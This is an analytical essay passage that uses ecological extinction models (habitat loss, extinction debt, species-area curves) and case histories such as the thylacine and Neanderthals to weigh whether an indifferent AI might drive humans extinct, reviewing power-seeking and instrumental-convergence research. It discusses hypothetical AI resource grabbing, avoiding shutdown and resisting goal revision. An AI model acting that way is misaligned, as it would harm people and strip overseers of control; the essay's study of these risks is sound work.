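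Traders on their way to get furs killed sea cows for meat. They were not hostile to the animal, did not compete with it, and gained nothing from its extinction. But they did not destroy its habitat either, since they had no use for the seaweed it ate.

*Steller's sea cow genome suggests this species began going extinct* argues, partly from the last population's low genetic diversity, that the decline began before people reached the region. *Steller's sea cow uncertain history illustrates importance of ecological context* replies that deep channels had always isolated that population, which could explain the low diversity without a wider decline. The dispute affects what we conclude about the species elsewhere, but not who killed the last sea cows.

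The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, was in no evident danger before intensive hunting began, according to *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk*. In the paper's simulations of populations of one million and three million mature birds, hunting alone could have ended the species within 350 years, even under assumptions strongly biased towards survival. The hunters may not have known this was possible. Ladle and colleagues quote a naturalist, James Orton, who could not decide afterwards whether shifting land, other animals or the climate had wiped out the great auk, despite clear evidence of overhunting.

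The passenger pigeon of North America is a mixed case. There were perhaps four billion in the nineteenth century, and the last died in captivity in 1914. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, which uses the pigeon as an analogy for shrinking tumours, attributes the first collapse to mass hunting and the clearance of hardwood forest. The pigeons relied on large flocks to escape predators and to find food and breeding sites, so the smaller groups that remained kept dwindling. Hunters mostly wanted meat to sell, and farmers and loggers wanted the land and timber. It is hard to say how the pigeon would have fared if people had only hunted it or only cleared its forests.

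People who live off an animal may keep hunting it until it runs out, because any animal one hunter spares is left for the next. Ladle and colleagues point out that rarity can make this worse by raising the price. The Chinese bahaba, a fish prized in traditional medicine, is now too scarce to support anybody's livelihood, but fishermen who live off other species still take one whenever they come across it.

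People sometimes decide to save a species too late. Whalers ate much of the Pinta Island tortoise population in the nineteenth century. In 1971 a zoologist found a single survivor, Lonesome George, and researchers tried to breed him with tortoises of related species. He died in 2012 without leaving viable offspring.

### Predators that people brought

The Stephens Island wren was a small, flightless bird. Rats that people had brought centuries before had probably wiped it out on the mainland, and by the 1890s it survived only on one island between New Zealand's two main islands. The government built a lighthouse there to keep ships off the rocks. The settlers brought cats, and within a few years the wren was gone. Several cats had probably gone wild on the island, though in the popular version of the story one cat, belonging to a lighthouse keeper, killed every bird.

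The lighthouse itself took up very little of the island. Gizmodo's list includes many other species lost to animals that people introduced. Black rats reached a New Zealand island by accident in 1964 and probably finished off the South Island snipe. In Turkey, people stocked two lakes with new fish to improve the local fisheries, and the introduced fish outcompeted the İznik shemaya and the Gölçük killifish. The Turkish cases are somewhat closer to the habitat-destruction model because the native fish lost what they needed to live, although they lost it to other fish.

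### Animals killed as a threat

Sheep farmers in Tasmania blamed the thylacine, a striped marsupial about the size of a large dog, for killing their flocks. They seem to have exaggerated, since they probably lost more sheep to dogs, thieves and poor management. A land company offered bounties from 1830, and the colonial government paid for more than 2,000 dead thylacines between 1888 and 1909. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in September 1936, about two months after the government gave the species legal protection. Researchers still disagree about how much disease and habitat loss contributed to the extinction.

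The Falkland Islands wolf was the islands' only native land mammal. Charles Darwin saw it in the 1830s and noted that people could kill it by holding out meat in one hand and stabbing it with a knife in the other. He predicted that it would soon be extinct, like the dodo. Fur traders killed many of the wolves, sheep farmers poisoned others, and the last known one died in 1876.

Both animals lived on land that people wanted for sheep. Farmers killed them on purpose because of what they might do, whereas under the habitat-destruction model they would have dwindled as the pasture spread, without anyone attacking them. In the thylacine's case, an exaggerated belief about the danger was enough to motivate the killing. People who could switch an AI off would resemble the thylacine more than the snail, because they too could be seen as a threat.

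Persecution often fails to eliminate a species, however. Americans shot, trapped and poisoned coyotes for generations, and coyotes now live in more of North America than they did before. The thylacine and the Falkland wolf, which did go extinct, were confined to islands and had no refuge elsewhere.

### Diseases eradicated on purpose

The viruses that cause smallpox and rinderpest, a cattle disease, are the clearest examples of deliberate eradication, although viruses are not species in the everyday sense. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. International agencies declared the world free of rinderpest in 2011.

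Smallpox vaccinators traced each outbreak and immunised the people around it until the virus ran out of people it could infect. They destroyed its habitat in order to eradicate it, so extinction by habitat loss can be hostile. The campaigns took enormous effort, and similar attempts against malaria have so far failed. The extinction of smallpox is also incomplete, because laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus.

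### Gorillas

Gorillas, Russell's example of a species at humanity's mercy, are far from extinct, but the IUCN lists both gorilla species as Critically Endangered. Each species has two subspecies. Western lowland gorillas number roughly 300,000, though surveys suggest they are declining by 2 or 3 per cent a year. There are several thousand eastern lowland gorillas, about 1,000 mountain gorillas and perhaps 300 Cross River gorillas.

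The causes of gorillas' decline do not fit a single motive. Hunters illegally kill them for meat. Ebola killed thousands in Gabon and the Republic of the Congo around 2000. Farmers, loggers and miners clear or break up their forest, and new logging roads let hunters in. Gorillas breed slowly, so even modest losses take a long time to make up.

Mountain gorillas have done better. The population in the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, fell to about 250 around 1980 and has since passed 600. Rangers guard the gorillas, tourists pay a great deal to see them, and vets treat those that are injured. In 2018 the IUCN moved the subspecies out of the Critically Endangered category.

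This recovery supports Russell's point that gorillas depend on what people allow. But people worked hard to save these gorillas, so their recovery does not show what happens to a species that nobody values. Western lowland gorillas may be more informative. Most live outside protected areas, and they survive largely because people have not yet found it worthwhile to use all their forest.

### Neanderthals and other hominins

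Another comparison likens AI to our own species and present-day humans to the other hominins, which are now extinct. In the forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, kpurens argues from the prehistoric loss of large mammals that direct competition with people seems to have raised their risk of extinction. Hunting for food would also explain that loss. kpurens notes that Africa, where large animals evolved alongside people, lost far fewer of them.

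A reader commenting below the post applies the idea to hominins, claiming that our species "out-competed, displaced, and extinguished" every other large-brained ape on our side of the split from chimpanzees, and that we will probably suffer the same fate if AI becomes ecologically competitive with us. The reader offers no evidence, and all three examples of earlier victims died out before *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago. *Ardipithecus* lived more than four million years ago, and *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis* had disappeared by about a million years ago. Earlier members of our lineage may have competed with some of them, but that is hard to test from scattered fossils.

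Neanderthals are a better candidate. They vanished from Europe about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of the main spread of *Homo sapiens* there, although they had survived earlier ice ages. The two groups hunted many of the same animals. Other hominins, such as the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia, also disappear from the fossil record at roughly the time our species was spreading. The simplest explanation for this shared timing is that our species contributed to the disappearances.

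But Neanderthals were already few, scattered and in some places inbred. Population models suggest that inbreeding and bad luck could have wiped out groups that small even without competitors, and the climate was also unstable. Neanderthals did not disappear completely, either. Most people whose ancestors come from outside Africa carry roughly 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA, because *Homo sapiens* absorbed some of them. There is little evidence that the two fought.

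*Homo sapiens* may have starved the Neanderthals out by taking the game they lived on, which would be exploitation competition. This is only one of several explanations that fit the evidence, and researchers have not found a way to separate it from the others. If it is correct, the Neanderthals are a much closer parallel to the proposed human case than a snail on one hill, because they were intelligent, used tools, and lived across a large part of Europe and western Asia.

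## How taking land ends a species nobody targets

If *Homo sapiens* did starve out the Neanderthals, they would not have needed to take all the game. A simple ecological model shows how a species can die out while part of its habitat is still intact.

### The patch model

Imagine a butterfly that lives in meadows scattered across a wide area. A single colony may die out in a bad summer, and butterflies from other meadows may later fly in and start a new one. The species lasts as long as new colonies appear at least as fast as old ones vanish. The ecologist Richard Levins put this idea into an equation in 1969, and others later added habitat destruction. With one letter changed, the version in Bascompte (2003), *Extinction thresholds*, is:

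dp/dt = c p(1 − D − p) − m p

In this equation, p is the share of all patches that the species occupies, and D is the share that people have permanently destroyed. That leaves 1 − D − p as the share that is intact but empty. The colonisation rate, c, measures how quickly an occupied patch produces new colonies, and m is the rate at which colonies die out. The first term is the rate at which the species gains colonies, and the second is the rate at which it loses them.

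The population is steady when gains equal losses. Setting dp/dt to zero and dividing by p gives c(1 − D − p) = m, so the steady share of occupied patches is:

p* = 1 − D − m/c

Suppose m/c is 0.3. If people have destroyed nothing, the species occupies 70 per cent of the patches. If they destroy half the patches, it ends up in 20 per cent of the original patches. Once they have destroyed 70 per cent, p* is zero and the species dies out, although 30 per cent of its habitat remains.

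The species dies out because too many migrants have nowhere to land. When m/c is 0.3, an average colony would found about 3.3 others before dying out if every migrant reached an intact, empty patch. With 70 per cent of the patches gone, 70 per cent of the migrants fail, and the average colony founds at most one. If people destroy any more patches, colonies die out faster than new ones replace them, even if nobody touches the remaining meadows.

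In this model, the species dies out once the share of habitat destroyed equals the share it occupied before the destruction began (70 per cent in the example). Ecologists call this the Levins rule and use it to estimate the threshold without measuring c or m. Epidemiologists use the same mathematics for infections, with people as the patches and vaccination as the destruction of habitat. This is why vaccinators can eradicate a disease such as smallpox without reaching everybody.

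The model treats the landscape as an infinite number of identical patches, all equally easy to reach. Ovaskainen and Hanski (2003), in *Extinction threshold in metapopulation models*, call such assumptions "blatantly unrealistic". In more realistic versions, species often go extinct after less habitat loss. If migrants can reach only neighbouring patches, colonies form clusters and many migrants arrive at patches that are already occupied. Bascompte accounts for this by multiplying the threshold by one minus a measure of clustering, so a clustering of 0.2 would lower the threshold in the example from 70 per cent to 56 per cent.

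Small colonies also have problems that the basic equation leaves out. Their members may fail to find mates, be too few to survive their predators, or inbreed. Ecologists call this the Allee effect. Bascompte and his colleague Andrew Liebhold estimated its size for the gypsy moth, a forest pest in North America, using records from scent-baited traps. An isolated colony tends to die out by itself once the traps catch fewer than about 107 males.

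Thresholds are hard to observe in the wild because extinctions take so long. The best evidence comes from the Glanville fritillary, a butterfly of the Åland Islands in Finland. *Ecological and genetic basis of metapopulation persistence of the Glanville fritillary butterfly* describes a study area with 4,415 dry meadows, grouped into 125 nearly separate networks. Ovaskainen and Hanski use a version of the model that accounts for each meadow's size and position. It correctly ranked the networks by how much of each the butterfly occupied, and many networks fell below the apparent threshold. The same method worked for the three-toed woodpecker.

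*Birds in Anthropogenic Landscapes*, a study of forest loss in Brazil, notes that ecologists have proposed thresholds at less than 30 per cent of habitat remaining. That is close to the figure in the worked example, but the threshold depends on the species. A species that spreads easily and rarely loses a colony can survive on much less habitat.

### Extinction debt

A species below its threshold may take a long time to die out. In *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, Tilman, May and colleagues (1994) called these delayed extinctions a debt, meaning future losses from habitat that people have already destroyed. In a small example, the last adult Chinese paddlefish lived on after the species could no longer reproduce.

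Tilman and May's team extended the patch model to many species that compete for the same patches. A stronger competitor immediately displaces a weaker one from any patch it reaches, but the weaker species survive because they are better at reaching new patches. Habitat destruction therefore harms the strongest competitor first, because it is the worst at spreading. If it originally held 20 per cent of the patches, and the others were progressively rarer, it eventually dies out if people destroy 20 per cent of the habitat. The second species dies out at 49 per cent and the third at 67 per cent. Extinction can come hundreds of generations after the destruction, so a species that is still common may already be doomed.

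The result depends on strong competitors being poor at spreading, so it may not apply to humans, who dominate most of the places where they live but are also extremely good at spreading. In *Extinction debts and risks faced by abundant species*, McCarthy, Lindenmayer and Drechsler doubt that the assumption is generally true even of other species.

Clearing one large block of habitat does far less harm to the populations outside it than clearing the same area in small pieces. In *Habitat Destruction and the Extinction Debt Revisited*, Loehle points out that the debt model applies to damage scattered finely across a landscape, as when houses and roads break up a forest. He imagines a square of 10,000 cells in which people destroy one solid block of 900. The model would treat this as a 9 per cent cut in every species' reproduction. But only the cells along the edge of the block lose offspring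 to it, so reproduction in the remaining habitat falls by just 0.66 per cent. Loehle concludes that the model predicts too many extinctions when the damage leaves large areas undisturbed.

How long doomed species take to disappear depends partly on how many individuals there were to begin with. *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups* (Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues, 2016) measured the half-life of extinction debt, the time it takes for half of the doomed species to disappear. For mammals, birds, reptiles and plants, this half-life rose roughly with the square root of the average number of individuals per species before the habitat loss, so four times as many individuals would mean about twice the delay. Ovaskainen and Hanski add that the delay is longer for long-lived species, and longest for those close to their threshold.

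Common species can also survive very large losses for a while. *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities* models British birds losing 15.3 per cent of their individuals every decade. In the model, only about 1.3 species die out per decade until 2300, by which time roughly 1 per cent of today's birds would be left. Extinctions then speed up.

For humans, a delay of hundreds of generations would mean several thousand years. An AI could in principle do the decisive damage long before the last people died, and might even have stopped doing damage by then. But unlike butterflies, people could plan to use that time to repair the damage or move.

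### The species–area relation

The patch model follows particular species. To estimate how many species a region will lose, ecologists usually start from the fact that larger areas contain more of them:

S = cA^z

S is the number of species and A is the area. The constant c depends on the region and the kind of organism, and is unrelated to the colonisation rate above. The exponent z sets how quickly the number of species rises with area, and many studies use about 0.25.

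To predict extinctions, researchers apply the formula to the area before and after clearance. The constant cancels out, so the share of species left is the share of area left, raised to the power z. If z is 0.25 and people clear half the area, the share of species left is 0.5^0.25, or 0.84, so the region loses about 16 per cent of its species. If they clear 90 per cent, it loses about 44 per cent. Even if they clear 99 per cent, the formula predicts that almost a third of the species will survive.

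These predictions are nearly always much higher than the number of observed extinctions. One explanation is extinction debt. The ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell offered another in *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011). The curve comes from surveys that count a species once someone finds one individual, but a species dies out only when it loses its last. Suppose a wood has four trees of a species, one in each corner. A surveyor can find the species by searching one corner, but a developer would have to clear all four to get rid of it. Reading the curve backwards ignores this difference. In Scientific American's *Hidden Assumption Inflates Species-Loss Predictions*, Hubbell says the method amounts to assuming that even the smallest loss of population dooms a species.

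Critics replied that He and Hubbell had calculated the wrong number. A post on the blog Southern Fried Science gives the example of loggers cutting down most of a forest. Few species would be extinct the next morning, because many would still be alive in the remaining fragment. But populations there would keep dying out, and the eventual number of extinctions would be "very much higher".

Other replies were about the mathematics. The blogger rpg (2011), in *Species-area relationships don't overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss*, complained that one step in the proof was merely asserted, though it looked as if it should be true. Axelsen, Roll and colleagues (2013), in a comment with the same title as the original paper, defended the backward calculation as correct. The reply by He and Hubbell, *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships*, maintained that the calculation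 considerably overestimates extinction because of the way surveys sample species. Fattorini and Borges (2012) argued the opposite in *Species-area relationships underestimate extinction rates*.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. *Estimating species extinction rates* (He, Yang and Hubbell, 2012) describes the backward method as an estimate of imminent extinctions, not of extinctions to which species are already committed. The objection looks strong for losses on the day the land is cleared. It is much less help in determining how many species will eventually die out, which matters more for the habitat-destruction model.

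However that dispute ends, the species–area relation predicts how many species will die out, not which ones. A prediction that 44 per cent of species will die out does not mean that each has a 44 per cent chance of doing so. Loehle observes that much of the increase in species with area comes from including more kinds of habitat, such as different soils, altitudes and rainfall. A species that needs one kind of soil may disappear when people plough the first field, while one that lives almost anywhere may hardly be affected. The formula therefore can't give the probability that humans would die out, even if an AI used 90 per cent of the Earth's land.

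### Competition without aggression

All three models describe extinction without mentioning anger, fear or fighting, but they may still involve competition. Ecologists distinguish exploitation competition, as when a tall tree shades out seedlings, from interference competition, in which one organism attacks another or keeps it away, as when a hummingbird chases another from a flower. Moravec's robot scenario involves exploitation competition.

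Rivalry is closer to interference, since the tree does not treat the seedlings as opponents. The habitat-destruction model therefore requires a conflict over resources but not rivalry. Two species that use different resources, or share a plentiful one, do not harm each other in this way. Lions and zebras, for example, breathe the same air without competing for it.

The overlap in needs can be quite narrow. The cement company in Pahang and the snail *Plectostoma sciaphilum* needed the same hill for entirely different reasons. The builders of San Francisco had no use for the deerweed that fed the Xerces blue, but they wanted the ground it grew on. Similarly, an AI with no use for food would still conflict with humans if it wanted the land or sunlight that crops need. An AI that wanted only metals from asteroids would not have this conflict, however little it cared about humans.

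In the simplest ecological models of exploitation competition, two species depend on one scarce resource, and the winner is the one that can survive on less of it. If one grass can lower soil nitrogen below the level another grass needs, the second grass dies out. Strength and intelligence don't affect the outcome. Machines could have this kind of advantage over people because they don't need food or oxygen and can run in places too cold for crops. But present machines need electricity, spare parts and a great deal of human maintenance, so they would not outlast people for long.

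One species' waste can also harm another, even if the two need none of the same resources. A factory may poison a river that it has no use for. In *Human-caused environmental change*, Tilman and Lehman (2001) suggest that changes to the environment might come to cause more extinctions than direct habitat destruction does. They expected that within 50 to 100 years, conditions in some regions might fall outside the range in which many local plants evolved. Loehle points out that D in the patch model can stand for a general fall in fertility as well as for destroyed sites. A pollutant that cut a species' reproduction everywhere could therefore have the same effect as clearing its habitat.

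### Humans as a species that could lose its habitat

Pincheira-Donoso, Harvey and colleagues note in *Temporal and spatial patterns of vertebrate extinctions during the Anthropocene* that studies consistently link extinction to a small range, few offspring and habitat loss, across regions and types of animal. A species with a specialised diet or habitat is also at greater risk, because it has no alternative when it loses what it depends on.

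Humans have only one of these traits, slow breeding. They usually have one child at a time and take well over a decade to mature. Andermann and colleagues mention that population growth rate, along with body size, may have influenced which mammals died out in prehistory. By their count, the elephants' order had 17 species 126,000 years ago, and only 2 of them remain.

In most other respects, humans are very unlike the typical victim of habitat loss. They are numerous and widespread, and they eat many kinds of food. They also change their surroundings with clothes, fires, wells and greenhouses, so the amount of land they can live on is not fixed. This violates the patch model's assumption that a species can live only in the patches that are left.

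If we apply the model to humans anyway, m/c must be very small, because people rarely disappear from a whole region for good and they resettle empty land quickly. If m/c is 0.01, humans survive until they have lost 99 per cent of their habitat. One per cent of the world's land is about 1.5 million square kilometres, nearly the area of Mongolia. The exact number means little, since nobody has measured m/c for humans and an AI might not let refugees cross its land. But it illustrates that, if land were all that people lost, nearly all of it would have to be converted before they went extinct.

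Taking land removes a species' habitat patch by patch, but a global change in the air, temperature or light would affect every patch at once. Ovaskainen and Hanski calculated how a species' survival depends on whether its patches have bad years together. If the patches vary independently, the expected time to extinction rises exponentially with their number. With a correlation of 0.1, even an enormous number of patches protects the species no better than ten independent ones would. With perfect correlation, the whole network behaves like a single patch. Humans owe much of their safety to the fact that places as far apart as India and Peru don't usually have droughts at the same time. Too much waste heat or too little sunlight could affect both at once, leaving survivors nowhere better to go.

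So an AI could end humanity through habitat loss alone in roughly two ways, by using almost all the land or by changing conditions across the whole planet so much that people could not live even in shelters. Either would be a far larger change than the quarry or the dam in the case histories.

One reply is that people depend on much more than space to live in. Most of them could not survive without farming, and modern farming needs fuel, machinery, transport and fertiliser. Crops cover only about a tenth of the world's land, and about half of the world's people rely on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. An AI that took the best farmland, or the energy that fertiliser factories use, could starve billions of people while leaving most of the land alone. Much of people's ability to adapt also depends on industry. A greenhouse in Iceland or a desalination plant in the Gulf is useful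 only while someone can supply it with energy and parts.

This reply is persuasive about mass death but less so about extinction. Before farming, a few million people lived by hunting and gathering, and they had spread from tropical forest to the Arctic with stone tools. If farming and industry failed everywhere, some people could probably live that way again, although they would have few of the skills and much less wild game. Scattered groups might suffer from the Allee effect, with too few partners or too few people who knew how to make what they needed. Their recovery would depend largely on whether the AI stopped expanding. If it kept taking land, the failure of farming would be an early stage of extinction, and people would by then be much less able to resist.

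## Whether an indifferent AI would use resources on that scale

People kept taking more land because they needed to feed themselves and their children, and because they could sell whatever they didn't use. An AI doesn't eat or have children, so its reasons for expanding would have to come from its goals or from the people who run it. Indifference to humans is not itself a reason to expand. A farmer may care nothing about the thistles on a steep bank and still never plough it, because it isn't worth ploughing.

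Most writers on AI risk think an AI would still have a reason to expand because of instrumental convergence, the thesis Hawking relied on in his answer to the biologist.

### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any goal-seeking system would try to protect itself, keep its goals from changing, acquire resources, and use them efficiently. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot built to play chess. More computing power would improve its game, and money would buy chess books and tuition, so a harmless goal gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also benefit from getting resources early, because it could use them for longer and keep others from using them.

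Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent AI might have playing good chess as its only final goal. He also argues that some means would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He counts resources among these means because, as LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarises his argument, an AI could turn time, space, matter and energy into hardware, backups or protection, which would help with nearly any goal.

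An AI could find resources useful without taking enough of them to end humanity. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with most goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control. The third is by far the hardest to establish. Thorstad writes that he would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI that gave people no weight would lack that restraint. If it stopped short of taking everything, the reason would have to be its goal or the effort or risk involved in taking more.

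### Dividing 100 units of land

An invented example shows how an AI's goals and costs affect how much land it uses. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of land, using x units and leaving the remaining 100 − x for people to live on. It gives people no weight, so their share of the land doesn't affect its payoff.

If the payoff is simply x, the AI takes all 100 units.

Now suppose that the payoff is 20√x, so that each further unit adds less than the one before, and that taking over and running each unit subtracts 2 from the AI's net gain. The next unit adds about 10/√x to the payoff, which falls to 2 when x reaches 25. The AI stops there, with a payoff of 100 and a net gain of 50. If it took all 100 units, its payoff would be 200, but it would also have to subtract 200, leaving a net gain of zero.

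If the AI's goal is instead fully met at x = 40, perhaps because it needs that much land for a fixed number of machines, it has no reason to take more.

A goal is open-ended if more resources always serve it better, and bounded if extra resources eventually stop helping. An AI with an open-ended goal won't necessarily take everything. The AI with the square-root payoff would always gain something from more land, but it leaves three-quarters of the land to people it cares nothing about. An indifferent AI takes everything only if it gains more from the last unit than it gives up to get it.

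That condition can change even if the goal doesn't. If we subtract c from the payoff for each unit taken, the AI with the square-root payoff stops at 100/c² units. It takes 25 units when c is 2 and all 100 when c is 1. Better machinery could therefore deprive people of their remaining land by lowering c.

Bounded goals are also less safe than they look, because an AI may not be certain that it has met them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a machine with the goal of making exactly a million paperclips, which keeps using resources to check its count. Suppose that an AI gains 1,000 points for success and loses 2 points for each unit of land it uses. With 40 units it has a 10 per cent chance of failure, and every further ten units halve that chance. Going from 40 to 50 units adds 50 points to its expected gain from success, and going to 60 adds another 25, both more than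 the 20 points it loses for using ten more units. Going to 70 would add only 12.5, so the AI stops at 60. If it lost no points for using land, it would keep going until none was left.

A single task can also need an unknown amount of work. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers (cited in Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*). One proof would fully achieve the AI's goal, but it might use up the planet before finding one.

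### Taking resources from a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to test the claim that a powerful AI with no interest in humans would leave them alone. They model a universe of separate regions. An agent acts in each region and can spend resources from one region in another. It always finds the plan with the highest total payoff, which is the sum of its payoffs from all the regions. The agent is indifferent to a region if its payoff there is the same whatever state the region is in.

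The main result depends on a "cheap lunch", a plan that returns all the resources it uses plus some extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate more energy than went into making them. If a cheap lunch in the region the agent is indifferent to would let it do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources, then every optimal plan includes at least one action that extracts resources from that region.

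The theorem requires at least one action, which is a much weaker condition than total conversion. A single solar farm in a desert would satisfy it, and people could live beside the farm indefinitely.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a more drastic result in a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, which permanently destroys the bit, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If those regions contain at least m zeros, the agent burns all or all but one of the bits in the region it is indifferent to.

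Near-total destruction follows only because the agent has enough uses for the energy and loses nothing by burning a bit. Suppose each region has ten bits. If the agent has ten or more zeros to change elsewhere, it burns nine or ten of the bits in the region it doesn't value. If it has only three zeros to change, it needs three units of energy and has no use for the other seven bits.

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so plentiful in the universe that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI could use the asteroids and the Earth as well. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and plants and other living matter hold about another 100 million joules per square metre. They say that anyone trying to show that an AI would pass up this energy would have to show that it would lose more than it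 gained by taking it.

Their reply works if the payoff grows in proportion to resources, but abundance matters if returns diminish. Suppose the AI with the square-root payoff already has 10,000 units in space. One more unit on Earth would add only about 0.1 to its payoff, and taking that unit would subtract 2, so the AI would take none. But an AI built on Earth might need to use much of Earth before it could reach anything else.

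In the model, the agent trades only while it gains more from trading than from taking what it wants, whereas others had suggested that AIs would prefer to trade with people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their agent is close to omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on, and that the model handles other powerful agents only crudely.

Thorstad finds the theorems plausible but unsurprising. As an example, he says that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He objects that nobody has shown that an AI would give humans little or no weight, and that its designers could set that weight high. This is a serious objection to the wider argument for AI risk, but it does not address what an indifferent AI would do.

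### Keeping options open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume a particular kind of payoff. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to draw conclusions about most possible goals. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and its actions determine the probability of reaching each one. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent follows the best possible policy for collecting reward.

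"Most" here refers to the share of arrangements when any reward function's numbers are swapped between the states in every possible way. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and can choose shutdown, room A or room B. There are six ways to give these three states rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With a thousand final states, it would choose shutdown in only one of every thousand arrangements. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this and apply it to Pac-Man, where most reward functions make staying alive the best choice for an agent that cares about the long term.

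"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a state's power as, roughly, the average over possible reward functions of the best result the agent can get from there. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent with one place to settle can expect a reward of 1/2, and an agent that can choose between two can expect 2/3. With 99 choices it can expect 0.99, and one more choice adds about 0.0001. More options are nearly always better, but the benefit of each additional one soon becomes tiny, so even a small drawback could deter an agent from acquiring the last few.

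The theorems by Turner and colleagues are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not acquiring land or energy. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents that plan far ahead would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and they say it is not yet clear when seeking power would disempower others. The theorems also apply only to agents that behave optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complicated settings.

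Thorstad shows how much the theorem's result depends on counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender could reply that a clever agent would see that these states are much alike, but then we can't predict what it would do from the number of states. If the number does matter, designers could make AIs harmless by adding a Dreamland. The objection seems right about the counting, though an AI with a definite task would still have a reason to avoid shutdown if shutdown stopped it from finishing.

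### Goals that leave things out

An AI could do great harm without any general tendency to seek power if its goal omits something that people need. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several features that people value and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one feature means less of another. The robot always does better with more of the features in its goal, and it keeps increasing them as far as it can.

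If this process settles, every feature that the goal leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a feature it was told to increase, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Each of the four has a score, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. Suppose each score starts at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement pushes those two scores to about 7.1 each. If scores can't go below zero, the other two fall to zero and the total drops to about 14.1, which leaves people worse off even though revenue and engagement have improved.

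This is the formal result closest to the quarry at Bukit Panching, where the company wanted limestone and its plans left out the snail. If a goal omits human survival, and survival uses something needed to achieve the goal, the model predicts that survival will fall as low as it can.

But the result assumes that the AI pursues an open-ended goal without limit. An AI that needed only 40 units of land would not fit that assumption. The model also assumes that every omitted feature competes for the same resources, whereas lions and zebras share the air without competing for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better in theory by revising the AI's goal at regular intervals. This works only if the AI accepts the revisions and people notice the decline in time to make them.

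### Random goals and real choices

Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to leave less to chance and to keep its desires as they are. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options, but argues that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options by leaving fewer agents for it to interact with. On this account, agents with random desires would not tend to seek power.

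One reply is that resources are mostly useful for later choices, so a model has to include those choices to capture the resources' value. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, does this with decision trees. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and the probabilities it can give them. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more. If that position widens the range in every direction, practically every agent with any preferences will choose it. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power come close to widening the range in this way, though he warns that the comparison is idealised.

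Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and for many of these we can't predict what an agent will do from a general ranking of options by power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 60 per cent, with 20 per cent for each of the others. An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes prefers the first option, which makes success certain, over the second, which makes it 80 per cent likely. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 60 per cent chance instead of 50, so we can't predict the choice without knowing how easily the agent is satisfied.

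In the land example, too, one AI stops at 40 and the other takes everything because they differ in how easily they are satisfied. So the formal work supports the claim that resources are useful for most goals, but that how much an AI would take depends on its goal. This is a weaker claim than the one Bostrom's critics sometimes attack and his followers sometimes assume.

Tarsney makes one important exception, for an AI with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such an AI would find that power attractive under almost any goal, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up too much in the attempt. It might still leave most of the land alone, as people have left gorillas some of their forest.

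Two other papers question parts of the thesis. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support the dangerous version of it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an AI might abandon an expansion halfway through, though this would do little to reduce the danger if its next goal were also open-ended.

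### Several goals and several AIs

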